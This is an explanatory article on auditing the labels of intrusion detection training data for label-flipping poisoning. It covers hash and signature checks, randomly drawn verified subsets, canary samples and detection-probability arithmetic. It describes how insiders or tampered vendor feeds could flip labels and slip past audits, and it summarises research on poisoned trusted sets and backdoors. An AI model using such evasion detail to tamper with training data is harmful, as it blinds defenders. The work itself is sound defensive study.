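# Auditing the training labels of an intrusion detection model with verified subsets and planted canary samples

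## Where the labels come from and where they can be changed

An intrusion detection system is a device or program that monitors a computer or network for signs of unauthorised use. Older systems match traffic against signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that specialists write and update. Many newer systems use a model trained on traffic that somebody has already labelled as benign or as an attack. The model learns which traffic is hostile only from these labels, so a person who can alter them can change what the system detects without touching its code.

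Poisoning means tampering with training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by whether the attacker alters only the labels, only the inputs, or both. Altering only the labels is called label flipping, and it is the attack that a label audit is best suited to catch. In clean-label poisoning, the crafted traffic has correct labels, so the audit has no wrong labels to find.

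### Flows and retraining

Each label usually covers one whole flow, a summary record of a single network connection. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, identify each flow by five values (the two addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol) and describe it with 78 features, including packet counts, byte counts and the gaps between packets.

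A deployed model needs newly labelled flows because network traffic changes after training. New devices and applications join the network, and attackers change their methods (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025, *Network Intrusion Datasets*). Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, measured the effect on a classifier of security events from a web application rather than flows. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.905 to 0.465 when unfamiliar attack types appeared. Retraining on old and new events together raised it to 0.814.

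The old examples matter in such an update. Ariffin and colleagues trained a model in four rounds, each with new classes of traffic. When each round used only the new classes, the model's final accuracy was 0.0052, because it assigned nearly every flow to the latest attack types. When they kept 10% of each class's earlier flows and mixed them into every later round, accuracy reached 0.9994. Operators therefore have good reason to store labelled flows for reuse, but if someone changes a label in that store, it can harm the model again at each update.

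### The path of one label

Suppose an outside machine is guessing passwords on a company's SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely. One connection from that machine produces one flow, which should be labeled "attack".

Guerra, Catania and Veas (2021), in *Datasets are not Enough*, divide labeling methods into two groups. In the first, people inspect the traffic, by hand or with software that recommends labels. In the second, experimenters run attacks in a controlled network and label the traffic from what they know about the set-up. Alboushy and colleagues used the second method for 46,454 events. Their attack tools and simulated ordinary users had different addresses, so they labeled each event using its address and the recorded attack times. A working security team may also get labels from a rule-based detector or a vendor's feed.

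A label can be wrong from the moment its source assigns it. A dishonest analyst might mark a malicious SSH flow benign, a vendor's employee might edit the rule that would have caught it, or somebody might shift a start time in the testbed's attack log so that a whole block of attack flows is labeled benign. None of these counts as a changed label for an auditor, which is one that differs from what the source first assigned, because the source itself assigned "benign". Labels can also be wrong from the start without any attacker. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that experts struggle to establish what traffic really was, that detectors contradict one another, and that infected machines send legitimate traffic too.

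The source then sends the label to wherever the organisation keeps its records. Whoever controls the collecting software or the connection can change "attack" to "benign" on the way. This is still a changed label, but the organisation's earliest copy already holds the altered value, so only a record that the source made before sending would expose the change.

A label may be stored for months, during which anyone with write access can change it. In the system that Alboushy and colleagues built, analysts can add or relabel events in a shared database. The software checks the model against that database and retrains it when accuracy drops below 90%, so the model can learn from analysts' corrections. But because the same labels are used to test and train the model, an intruder who relabelled enough events could trigger retraining on the bad labels.

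Last, a script assembles the training set. It selects flows, converts label names into numbers and adds the stored examples from earlier rounds. Someone who edits the script or its output file can change the labels that reach the model without altering the store, so an auditor who examines only the store will miss the change.

Changing the labels takes little skill. *BRFID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection models that several participants train jointly, treats the attacker as an insider, or as a participant whose labelling pipeline someone has tampered with through the supply chain. Such an attacker doesn't need to be able to break cryptography or know the system's internal design. Ariffin and colleagues gave their attacker write access to the stored examples but no access to the model. Flipping every label in the store reduced accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053, even when the store held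 only 1% of each class's flows. The 1% is the size of the store, not the poisoning rate, since every stored label was flipped. An operator would be unlikely to miss such a large drop, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden will change far fewer labels.

### What the auditor has to find out

Three questions follow from this path, and each needs its own check.

1. Did anyone change the label after the organisation recorded it? A comparison of every label with a trusted copy, or with hashes or signatures made at recording, settles this.
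2. Was the label right when its source assigned it? Here the auditor needs evidence about the traffic from outside the label source. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) puts the time needed to label a dataset at no less than the time needed to generate it, so verifying everything a second time is rarely an option. The practical check uses a trusted reference subset: a small set of flows whose labels someone has verified independently and kept out of the attacker's reach.
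3. Did the model learn from wrong labels? To find out, the auditor tests the retrained model on flows whose correct labels are already known.

Canary samples are flows that the auditor plants with labels known in advance. They help detect label changes on parts of the path where no early record exists, such as inside a supplier's pipeline. If a planted label comes out different, something on that part of the path changed it.

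Whether a label is correct, whether it has been changed, and how much it affects the model are separate questions. A label can be wrong without anyone having changed it, and some changes are corrections by honest analysts. A handful of wrong labels may affect the model only a little, or a great deal if they all concern one kind of attack.

Some labels can't be audited until the auditor defines what makes them correct. *REFINE* (2026), a system that sorts security alerts, learns from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss an alert, and it is designed to allow for two analysts legitimately making different decisions about the same one. An auditor of such labels has to determine whether they record what the traffic was or what an analyst chose to do about it. The design also assumes that nobody manipulates the labels, so checking for manipulation is left entirely to the operator.

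### Comparing every label with its first record

The simplest way to find changed labels is to keep a full copy that the people and programs editing the working store cannot change. Before training, a program compares the two copies row by row. A million labels make a small file, and the comparison takes seconds.

Hashes serve the same purpose without a second copy of the data. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data. Any change to the data gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same code. The recording software computes a hash for each flow together with its label and puts it in protected storage. Before training, the auditor's software computes the hashes again, and every mismatch marks an altered record. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the hashes for a million flows take up 32 megabytes. With a single hash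 of the whole file, the auditor could tell that something had changed but not which label.

The list of hashes has to be protected from changes by the attacker, because anyone who can rewrite both a label and its hash can make them agree. Digital signatures ease that problem. The recorder signs each record with a private key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered record. The signature has to cover the flow's identifier, features and label together, because an attacker could copy a signature over the word "benign" alone from any benign record to a malicious one. The auditor also needs a protected list of which records exist, or an attacker could delete some without being noticed.

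The comparison covers every label, so as long as the copy, the hash list or the key is safe, it finds one changed label in a million as surely as it finds a thousand. An organisation that has such records should use them before it asks analysts to check samples.

Official guidance points the same way. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is a joint information sheet by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May 2025 and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. On the integrity of data, the sheet recommends that organisations:

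- use hashes to verify that nobody has altered data in storage or in transit;
- sign the original version of the data, and have each later revision signed by the person who made it;
- keep an append-only signed ledger of changes, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot edit old ones;
- sign a dataset when they take it in, and check the database's certificate each time a training run opens it.

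If the certificate check fails, the organisation should abort training and audit the whole database. The sheet's standard for the original training data also applies to new data and user feedback, so it covers every retraining round.

For labels, the signed revisions are probably the most useful item. Comparing hashes alone flags honest corrections along with malicious edits, and in a database where analysts relabel events every day, the list of mismatches would soon be too long to read. With a ledger, the auditor can set aside changes with valid signatures and check the rest first. An insider with a valid key can still sign a malicious change. The ledger then identifies the person responsible, but somebody still has to judge whether the new label is right. A check when the database opens comes too early to catch an edit in the assembly script, so the auditor should run the comparison on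 the file that the training program reads, after reversing any conversion of label names into numbers.

All of these methods compare data with the first recorded value, so they cannot detect a label that was already wrong when it was recorded. If the SSH flow entered the store as "benign", its hash will still match, and a valid signature will prove only where the wrong label came from. Later guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which the NSA co-sealed, states that checksums, hashes and signatures verify integrity against the source but miss anything that happened to the data before publication. It adds that comparisons in tests of model performance are invalid if the reference data are compromised. The same applies to a "trusted" copy that an attacker could have edited. The NSA sheet tells organisations to verify, as far as possible, that incoming data contain nothing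 inaccurate and to audit training data regularly, but it does not specify how many labels to check.

### The running example

In a hypothetical example, an organisation is about to retrain its model on 1,000,000 flows, of which 10,000 are attacks. An attacker has relabelled 1,000 of the attacks as benign.

| Label in the training set | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10,000 | 9,000 |
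| Benign | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Changing 1,000 attack labels in a million flows poisons 0.1% of all labels, or 10% of the labels on attack flows. A poisoning rate therefore means little unless one specifies which group of labels it refers to. The rarer attacks are, the further apart the two percentages will be. In CICIDS2017, a public benchmark of network traffic, attacks make up roughly 20% of the total volume, according to *BRFID*. In a million flows with that mix, the same 1,000 changes would affect only 0.5% of the attack labels.

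The rarity of attacks also makes the damage hard to detect from overall accuracy. If attacks make up 1% of the data, a retrained model that learned to miss one attack in ten and got everything else right would still be 99.9% accurate.

The altered flows are now among the 991,000 labeled "benign" and make up about one in every 991 of them. An auditor who suspected that the attack labels were wrong and rechecked all 9,000 flows still labeled as attacks would find none of the altered flows.

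If the organisation recorded the flows correctly, hashed them and kept the hashes safe, and the attacker edited the store afterwards, a full comparison lists all 1,000 altered records without an analyst having to look at any traffic. If the same 1,000 flows were already labelled "benign" when they arrived from a tampered vendor feed, the resulting training set is identical to the one in the first case, but every hash matches and the comparison finds nothing. The auditor must then find roughly one wrong label in a thousand by establishing what the traffic really was.

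## Building a reference subset that can be trusted

The auditor can establish what the traffic really was only for a small number of flows, the trusted reference subset. The share of those flows whose recorded labels turn out to be wrong then serves as an estimate for the whole training set. The work has five steps:

1. Freeze the list of flows waiting for the next training run (the production pool) and draw from it at random.
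2. Strip the recorded labels from the copies that go to the reviewers.
3. Let two reviewers establish separately what each flow was, from evidence that does not come from the label source.
4. Write down a verdict for every flow drawn, including those that nobody could settle.
5. Lock away the flows, verdicts and evidence, out of reach of anyone who can edit training labels.

### Why the draw has to be random

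Suppose the pool holds N flows, K of them with wrong labels, and the auditor draws n flows, giving each flow in the pool the same chance n/N of selection. On average, the draw will contain nK/N wrong labels. Dividing by n gives K/N, the pool's error rate, whichever labels the attacker altered. In the running example, a draw of 1,000 flows would contain on average nine labelled as attacks and 991 labelled benign, including one that the attacker has relabelled.

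The calculation fails for a hand-picked set because nobody knows each flow's chance of selection. An analyst might pick flows from incidents that the team investigated last year. If the attacker relabelled SSH flows from a guest network that the team never looked at, those flows had no chance of selection, and the set will look just as clean with 1,000 altered labels in the pool as with none. The set can also make the poisoning rate look too high, since investigated incidents tend to be the disputed ones. Later calculations cannot correct either error. Hand-picked flows are still useful, for example as known cases of a rare attack, but they cannot support an estimate of the poisoning rate.

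Flows don't need equal chances of being selected, as long as the auditor knows each flow's chance. It often makes sense to sample separately from the flows labelled benign and those labelled as attacks, and to weight each result by the size of its group.

The auditor should pick the random seed only after freezing the list of flows, because anyone who knows the seed in advance can run the same program and avoid tampering with the flows it selects. The draw should come before any filter that removes difficult flows. It should also come early, since packet captures take up so much space that an organisation may keep them for only a few days.

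### Establishing what a flow was

For the SSH flow in the earlier example, the best evidence is probably the SSH server's own log. Several hundred failed logins from one address in a few minutes leave little doubt, regardless of the vendor's feed. Logs from the machines at either end of a connection (endpoint logs) can also tie a flow to the program that opened it. The labelling software in *LMDG* (2025), a system for generating attack datasets, starts from a list of malicious processes on each affected machine and extracts their connections. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar reconstruction by Majorczyk and colleagues, who combined the attacking team's notes with process numbers and matched machine events to network flows.

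Endpoint logs leave gaps, though. In *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited 13 public datasets of encrypted traffic, where the task is to identify the application or website that produced each flow. One dataset includes logs from the phones that generated the traffic. With these logs, they could identify the application for only 68.46% of the flows, including some whose packets no longer held a readable server name. An organisation has no such logs for visitors' phones or outside machines, and an intruder who controls a machine may be able to edit its log.

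Packet captures fill some of the gaps. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, used them to check more than 65 classes of attack in seven public intrusion datasets. They located a flow in the capture by its addresses, ports and time, then asked a fixed series of questions, among them:

- Does the label describe what the flow did?
- Did the traffic come from the attacker's network or go to the victim's?
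- Did the attack run in full, or did the victim refuse the connection?

To save time, they grouped flows with nearly the same byte counts and the same destination port and examined one from each group, taking more if the first left doubts. The questions suit a label audit, but the grouping does not, because an attacker can relabel a few flows in a group of thousands and the one the reviewer examines will most likely be correctly labeled.

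For testbed traffic, the records of the experiment are the natural evidence, but the reviewer should look beyond the file that produced the labels. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) presents HERA, a tool that matches flows against a list of attacks with their times, addresses and ports, and labels every unmatched flow benign. If somebody deletes an attack from the list, HERA will label its flows benign, and a reviewer who reruns the tool with the same list will get the same wrong labels. The command history of the attacking machine would still show the deleted attack.

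Two people should judge each flow without seeing the recorded label or each other's verdict. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI for threat intelligence, two analysts developed labels independently from the evidence and settled every disagreement by discussion. They also started from labels that drew partly on a vendor's automatic annotations. That is reasonable when nobody suspects the vendor, but in a poisoning audit it would expose reviewers to the suspect label, and a reviewer who has read "benign" may look less hard for an attack. The auditor should also save the first verdicts before any discussion, because the number of disagreements helps show how reliable the final verdicts are.

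This process is slow. If each reviewer needs ten minutes per flow (an assumption for the running example), two reviewers who both check all 1,000 flows need about 333 hours in total, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

For some flows, neither reviewer will be able to tell whether the label is right. *VulValidate* (2026), an audit of labels on vulnerable software code, counted such cases separately: of 581 instances that people reviewed, 545 received the verdict "supported", 12 "contradicted" and 24 "insufficient evidence". If a review of 581 flow labels produced the same counts, the share of wrong labels would be between 2.1% and 6.2%, depending on how many of the 24 unresolved labels were wrong, and an honest report would give both figures. *VulValidate* leaves unresolved instances out of its corrected datasets, which makes sense for training, but an auditor who drops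 them from the count hides that uncertainty.

### How often labels are wrong without an attacker

A mismatch between verdict and label doesn't prove an attack, because network traffic labels are often wrong even without one. The best-studied case is the CICIDS2017 benchmark. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) rebuilt it from the original packet captures and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of its records. Most of these corrections concern how the software had cut the traffic into flows, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the labels were wrong.

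The software ended a TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag, which means that one side has finished sending, but a TCP connection normally closes only after both sides have sent a FIN. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the connection they came from. Engelen and colleagues call these fragments "TCP appendices" and found that they made up 25.9% of the dataset. A fragment's label may be right for its connection, but the fragment contains almost nothing of the attack, so the solution is to rebuild the flow.

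The label errors had a different cause. The creators of the dataset had labelled flows as attacks by their addresses and the time at which they occurred, without checking what they contained. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. Infected machines that tried to reach the botnet's controller, for instance, met with a refusal two times out of three. Engelen and colleagues moved the empty flows into a new category, "Attempted":

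| Attack class | Flows before the relabelling | Flows after |
|---|---|---|
| Web brute force | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 |
| Bot | 2,208 | 738 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,109 | 1,742 |
| Port scan (exempt from the relabelling) | 159,023 | 159,023 |

The reductions across all classes total about 9,100 flows, or roughly 2% of the attack flows and 0.4% of the whole dataset. Both shares are far below 20%, although 96% of the labels in the cross-site scripting class changed.

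Errors in constructing flows can cause labelling errors. When a fragment timed out, the software sometimes swapped source and destination in the next flow. The labelling rule depended on the direction, so it labelled some attack flows as benign.

Whether an attacker's empty connection counts as an attack depends partly on the definition. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that looks at each flow alone can't link a failed connection to a larger campaign. A security team might well still want such flows labelled as attacks. The auditor has to settle the definition in writing before the review begins, or the reviewers will report thousands of labels as wrong only because they define "attack" differently.

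Overall scores did not reveal these errors. A random forest, a standard classifier, reached an accuracy of 0.99 on both the original and the corrected data, but its F1 score for bot traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99.

Others found further errors in the same dataset. Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, report attacks that never received a correct label, along with duplicated and misordered packets. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, list doubtful labels among five classes of problems. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor and found many previously undocumented errors, from the running of the attacks to the labelling. Some errors have simple causes, such as a capture file in the 2018 data that holds the previous day's traffic and produces duplicate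 flows. Liu and colleagues tell users of their corrected version to delete that file. Even corrected data can need more cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports removing exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release of CICIDS2017.

The problem extends beyond these two datasets. In TON IoT, Flood and colleagues found that 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class were DNS requests, the routine look-ups that turn a site's name into an address. In the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, whole stages of an infiltration attack were labelled "benign". Real traffic can be mislabelled too, although its labels don't come from a script. Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024) report in *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets* that the labelling of UGR'16, a dataset of real traffic, missed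 botnet attacks in the part intended for training.

A low average rate of label errors can hide the loss of entire classes. Huang and Yang showed this with 84,990 flows from phones, using system logs to identify the application behind each flow. They replaced each flow's label with the most common application among the other flows in the same capture, much like giving one label to everything recorded during an attack. Only 4.54% of the labels changed, but 23 of the 47 applications disappeared from the training labels because they had so few flows. When a simple model was trained on the altered labels, its accuracy rose from 25.40% to 30.43%, but its balanced accuracy, which gives every application equal weight, fell from 25.59% to 15.13%.

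The ordinary error rate depends on the label source, the class of attack and the definition, so the auditor can't copy a single rate from this literature and has to measure it on the organisation's own flows, ideally from a period before any suspected attack. Even an ordinary error rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 wrong labels in the running example, four times as many as the attacker altered, and the auditor would need a larger sample to distinguish tampering from ordinary errors. Recording the direction of each mismatch helps, because the relabelled flows in CICIDS2017 were empty connections labelled as attacks, whereas the attacker in the running example hides real attacks among the benign flows.

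### The danger of keeping only the easy flows

Reviewers under time pressure will be tempted to replace the flows they can't label quickly with others. Huang and Yang measured how misleading the remaining flows can be. They built VisitTrace, a collection of labeled traffic from visits to 61 websites. A flow gets a website's label only if a request in the browser's list for that visit can be traced through the browser's log of network connections to that flow in the packet capture. Being recorded during the visit is not enough, since other programs use the network at the same time.

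As a shortcut, dataset builders often keep only the flows whose server name matches the website. Most encrypted connections send this name at the start, in a field called Server Name Indication. Of the 36,143 flows in VisitTrace, this rule kept 13.58%. Nearly all the others had a readable name that didn't match, but they were also part of the visit, because a web page loads images, scripts and advertisements from many other companies' servers.

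Huang and Yang then trained XGBoost, a widely used classifier, on the flows that passed the rule. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 82.05% on other flows that passed the rule and 39.18% on all the flows. A second model, trained on the same number of flows but drawn without regard to server names, scored 56.11% on flows that passed the rule and 54.75% on all the flows. Since the training sets were the same size, the difference came from how the flows were chosen. Huang and Yang don't claim that the gap would be as wide in other datasets, and VisitTrace holds only flows that they managed to trace.

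In an intrusion audit, the flows that are easiest to verify are likely to come from company machines with good logs and familiar services. The label source was also most likely to label those flows correctly, so a reference subset made only of them will underestimate how many labels are wrong. An attacker could also learn which labels are safe to change. If auditors always discard flows from unmanaged devices, the check can't catch someone who relabels attacks on those devices.

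The remedy is to count every drawn flow, including those the reviewers couldn't settle. If many cases remain open, the auditor can investigate a random sample of them much more thoroughly and use the result to estimate how many of the rest are mislabeled. This takes a lot of work per flow, but it lets the auditor measure the error rate in the hardest part of the pool instead of guessing it.

### Evidence that does not share the label's weakness

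Checking a label against a second source helps little if the same thing can mislead both sources. Developers of malware detectors, for example, commonly train their models on files labelled by antivirus products, often combining the verdicts of many products. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, showed that an attacker can exploit errors in these verdicts. They submitted altered files to 13 antivirus engines and found ways to make malicious files pass as benign and, with 10 of the 13, to make harmless files look malicious.

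Eight detectors trained on such labels misclassified 92.08% of the files the attack targeted, although the poisoned files made up only 0.06% of the training data for each target. Average F1 scores on clean test files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of the attack. The attack still succeeded in 82.14% of cases under the strongest of six defences.

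Because the source itself assigned the wrong labels, hashes and signatures would not have helped, and a check against a second antivirus engine could well have confirmed the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues worked with files, so their success rates don't apply directly to network flows. But a company that labels flows with a rule-based detector and verifies them with another vendor's rules is in a similar position, particularly if both vendors draw on the same lists of hostile addresses. A useful test is whether one person or one mistake could make both the label and the check wrong. That is usually not possible when a vendor's feed is checked against the login server's own log, but it is possible when two careful reviewers both rely on the vendor's description of an event, however well they agree.

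### What happens when the trusted set is poisoned

Many defences against poisoning start from a small set of data that the defender believes to be clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five such defences perform when that set is slightly contaminated. The experiments used images, not network traffic.

| Purpose of the defence (and measure) | Poisoned items in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set | Chance, or no defence |
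|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned images (share found) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| Recognise models with a backdoor (AUC, the area under the ROC curve) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Remove a backdoor with Neural Cleanse (attacks that still succeed) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| Remove a backdoor with I-BAU (attacks that still succeed) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
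| Train despite wrong labels (accuracy) | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify inputs carrying a chosen pattern. In the first result, a single poisoned image in 100 left the detector far worse than guessing. The last row is closer to a label audit because it concerns plain label flipping. The damage there was much milder, and the defence still worked better than no defence with a fifth of the trusted labels wrong.

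A direct comparison of labels tolerates errors in the reference subset better than the first detector did, because one bad entry among 1,000 flows shifts the estimated poisoning rate by only 0.1 percentage points. But in the running example the poisoning rate among all labels is itself 0.1%, so a draw of 1,000 flows contains one altered label on average. An insider who can change the verdict on that one flow can make the pool look clean.

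Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can tell poisoned items from clean ones. They gave 48 inspectors from three labelling companies sets of 1,000 small images, each with 10% poisoned items. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned items when the attack changed only the labels. When it changed the images but left the labels correct, they missed over 86%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

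When poisoned labels are rare, false flags are the bigger problem. Suppose reviewers with the same error rates examined 10,000 flows labelled benign in the running example. About ten of those labels would be altered, and the reviewers would catch nine. They would also flag about 900 correctly labelled flows. Analysts with logs and captures may do much better than people looking at small pictures, or they may do worse because flows are harder to read than photographs. Either way, every flagged flow needs a second, slower review before its label counts as wrong.

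The paper mainly proposes an automatic method for picking clean items out of a poisoned dataset. Existing methods often did worse than picking at random, but Zeng and colleagues report that theirs selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. The method could be valuable for a defence that only needs some clean examples. An auditor can't use it to estimate a poisoning rate, because it selects items that look clean, as a person picking them by hand would.

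### Custody, ageing and replacement

The finished subset needs stronger protection than the training data it checks. A sound arrangement is a separate store that the auditor controls, with hashes and signatures like those described earlier and no write access for analysts, vendors or the training software. The list of selected flows must also stay secret, because an attacker who learns it can avoid detection by relabelling only the flows outside the subset. For the same reason, the auditor should run the comparison on their own systems, using a copy of the whole training file, since asking the data team for the labels of 1,000 named flows would reveal the list.

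The store should hold each verdict with the evidence for it, the reviewers' names, the date and the definition of an attack that applied. Without the evidence, nobody can check a verdict later. In one public dataset that Huang and Yang examined, the labels came from server names, but they could recover the name from the released packets for only 4.98% of the flows. They recommend that builders also record which flows they left out, and they accept controlled access to sensitive evidence as long as independent checks remain possible. Packet captures may contain passwords and private messages, so an organisation will probably want to restrict access anyway.

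Even a well-guarded subset goes out of date, partly because the pool changes. A sample from January can't contain the devices and attacks that first appeared in June. The verdicts can also become outdated. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that traffic which is benign today might be malicious tomorrow. For example, an investigator may discover that a harmless-looking server had been controlling infected machines. The auditor should therefore date every verdict and recheck the affected flows when such evidence emerges.

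The auditor can reuse part of the verified subset in later training runs. Suppose the auditor has verified 1,000 of a million flows, and for the next run the operator keeps 900,000 of the million and adds 100,000 new ones. If the operator didn't know which flows were verified when choosing what to keep, the remaining verified flows, about 900, are still a random sample of the old data. Verifying another 100 flows, drawn at random from the new data, makes the subset representative of the full training set again. This takes about 33 hours of review, compared with 333 for an entirely new subset.

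The subset can't be reused indefinitely, however. When the auditor reports a wrong label and someone corrects it, the correction reveals that the flow was in the subset. It also makes the subset cleaner than the pool, because nobody has corrected the wrong labels outside it. If the auditor replaced only the exposed flows and compared the labels again, the result would underestimate the pool's error rate. It is safer to retire the whole batch in use and draw a new one at random. The old flows can still be used as training examples or to check whether anyone has changed their labels since, but they should no longer count towards the estimate.

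## How many labels to check for a given poisoning rate

A random sample of 1,000 flows from the running example contains one altered label on average, but about 37% of such samples contain none, and an audit based on one of those would miss the attack. To choose a better sample size, the auditor needs the detection probability, which is the chance that a sample contains at least one altered label.

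The calculation is simplest if every label was correct before the attack, because any mismatch between a label and the reviewers' verdict then proves tampering. Real labels also contain ordinary errors, and reviewers must check more flows to distinguish those errors from tampering. The simple calculation therefore gives the minimum sample size.

### The detection formula

Let p be the poisoning rate in the group from which the auditor draws. A flow drawn at random has an intact label with probability 1 − p, and n such flows all have intact labels with probability (1 − p)^n. The audit succeeds in every other case:

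detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a poisoning rate of 1%, 100 flows give a detection probability of 63%, 200 flows give 87%, and 299 flows give just over 95%. To find the sample size directly, the auditor decides what probability of missing the attack is acceptable and solves for n, rounding up:

n = ln(miss probability) / ln(1 − p)

ln is the natural logarithm, and 95% detection means a miss probability of 0.05. The last column of the table assumes 20 minutes of work per flow, 10 for each of two reviewers.

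| Poisoning rate in the group sampled | Flows for 95% detection | Flows for 99% detection | Reviewer hours for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 10 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | 100,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the poisoning rate makes the audit about ten times as much work. The audit in the last row would take one person roughly 50 years.

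When the poisoning rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the sample size for 95% detection is about 3/p. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, derives this "Rule of Three" for checking election results. Under the rule, the sample should be large enough that the auditor expects it to contain three bad items.

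### The exact size for a finite training set

The formula treats each draw as if the auditor had put the previous flow back. In practice nobody checks the same flow twice, and every intact flow that leaves the pool slightly raises the share of altered labels among the rest. For N flows with K altered labels, the exact result comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

detection probability = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

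C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction compares the number of samples that avoid every altered label with the number of all possible samples. A computer can find the smallest sufficient n by trial, but Aslam and colleagues also give a formula for a pocket calculator:

n ≈ (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − (miss probability)^(1/K))

They prove that it never gives too small a sample and that, for detection probabilities up to 99.75%, the sample is at most three items larger than necessary.

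For most audits the correction is too small to matter. In a set of 1,000,000 flows with 1,000 altered labels, it reduces the sample from 2,995 to 2,990. With only 10 altered labels, it reduces the sample from 299,572 to about 259,000, but reviewers must still check about a quarter of the training set. With a single altered label, a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the flows.

Swapping the sample size n and the number of altered labels K doesn't change the exact detection probability. A sample of 2,990 flows has a 95% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered labels, so a sample of 1,000 flows has a 95% chance of including one only if the attacker has altered at least 2,990. An auditor who can check only a fixed number of labels can use this to calculate the smallest attack they are likely to detect.

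### The same calculation in cloud storage

Companies that store files with an outside provider have a similar problem. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) describes how a customer can check that the provider still has a file without downloading it. Before uploading the file, the customer computes a short tag for each block. Later the customer picks blocks at random, and the provider has to return a proof computed from those blocks and their tags. If the provider has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 blocks detects this with a probability above 99%. The simple formula gives a minimum of 459 blocks for 99%, and the exact formula gives 448.

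These checks take far less work than label reviews. In the experiments, verifying a 64-megabyte file took about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without. Ateniese and colleagues concede that spot checks fail when the provider has corrupted only a few blocks. They therefore add redundant blocks, which let the customer repair small losses. A provider then has to corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage, and random checks are good at detecting corruption that widespread.

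For training labels, redundancy would help only against changes made in storage, which a full hash comparison finds anyway.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to audit a company that fine-tunes its own model for a client. If the company has corrupted 100 of the 1,000 blocks of the computation, a client who checks ten blocks has about a 65% chance of noticing. The paper adds that this single-round figure understates how well spot checks deter cheating.

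Repeated rounds also help in a label audit, provided each uses a new random draw. In the running example, checking 1,000 flows gives a 63% chance of detection. If the altered labels stay in the pool and the auditor draws 1,000 fresh flows before each of three retraining runs, the combined chance is 95%. Checking the same 1,000 flows three times would leave it at 63%, so rechecking mostly the same subset adds little chance of finding labels that were already wrong when the auditor first drew it. Spreading the checks over three rounds does mean that one or two models may learn from the altered labels before anyone finds them.

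### Why the size of the training set hardly matters

At a poisoning rate of 1%, a 95% chance of finding at least one altered label requires checking 258 labels in a set of 1,000 flows, 294 in a set of 10,000, and 299 in a set of a million or a billion. The number of checks depends mainly on the chance that each draw hits an altered label, which is 1% whatever the size of the set. Aslam and colleagues compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

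Setting the sample size as a fixed percentage of the training set therefore makes little sense. In the running example, a 1% sample would be 10,000 flows, over three times as many as the audit needs. In a training set of 20,000 flows with the same poisoning rate of 0.1%, a 1% sample would be 200 flows, and the probability of detecting the poisoning would be about 18%.

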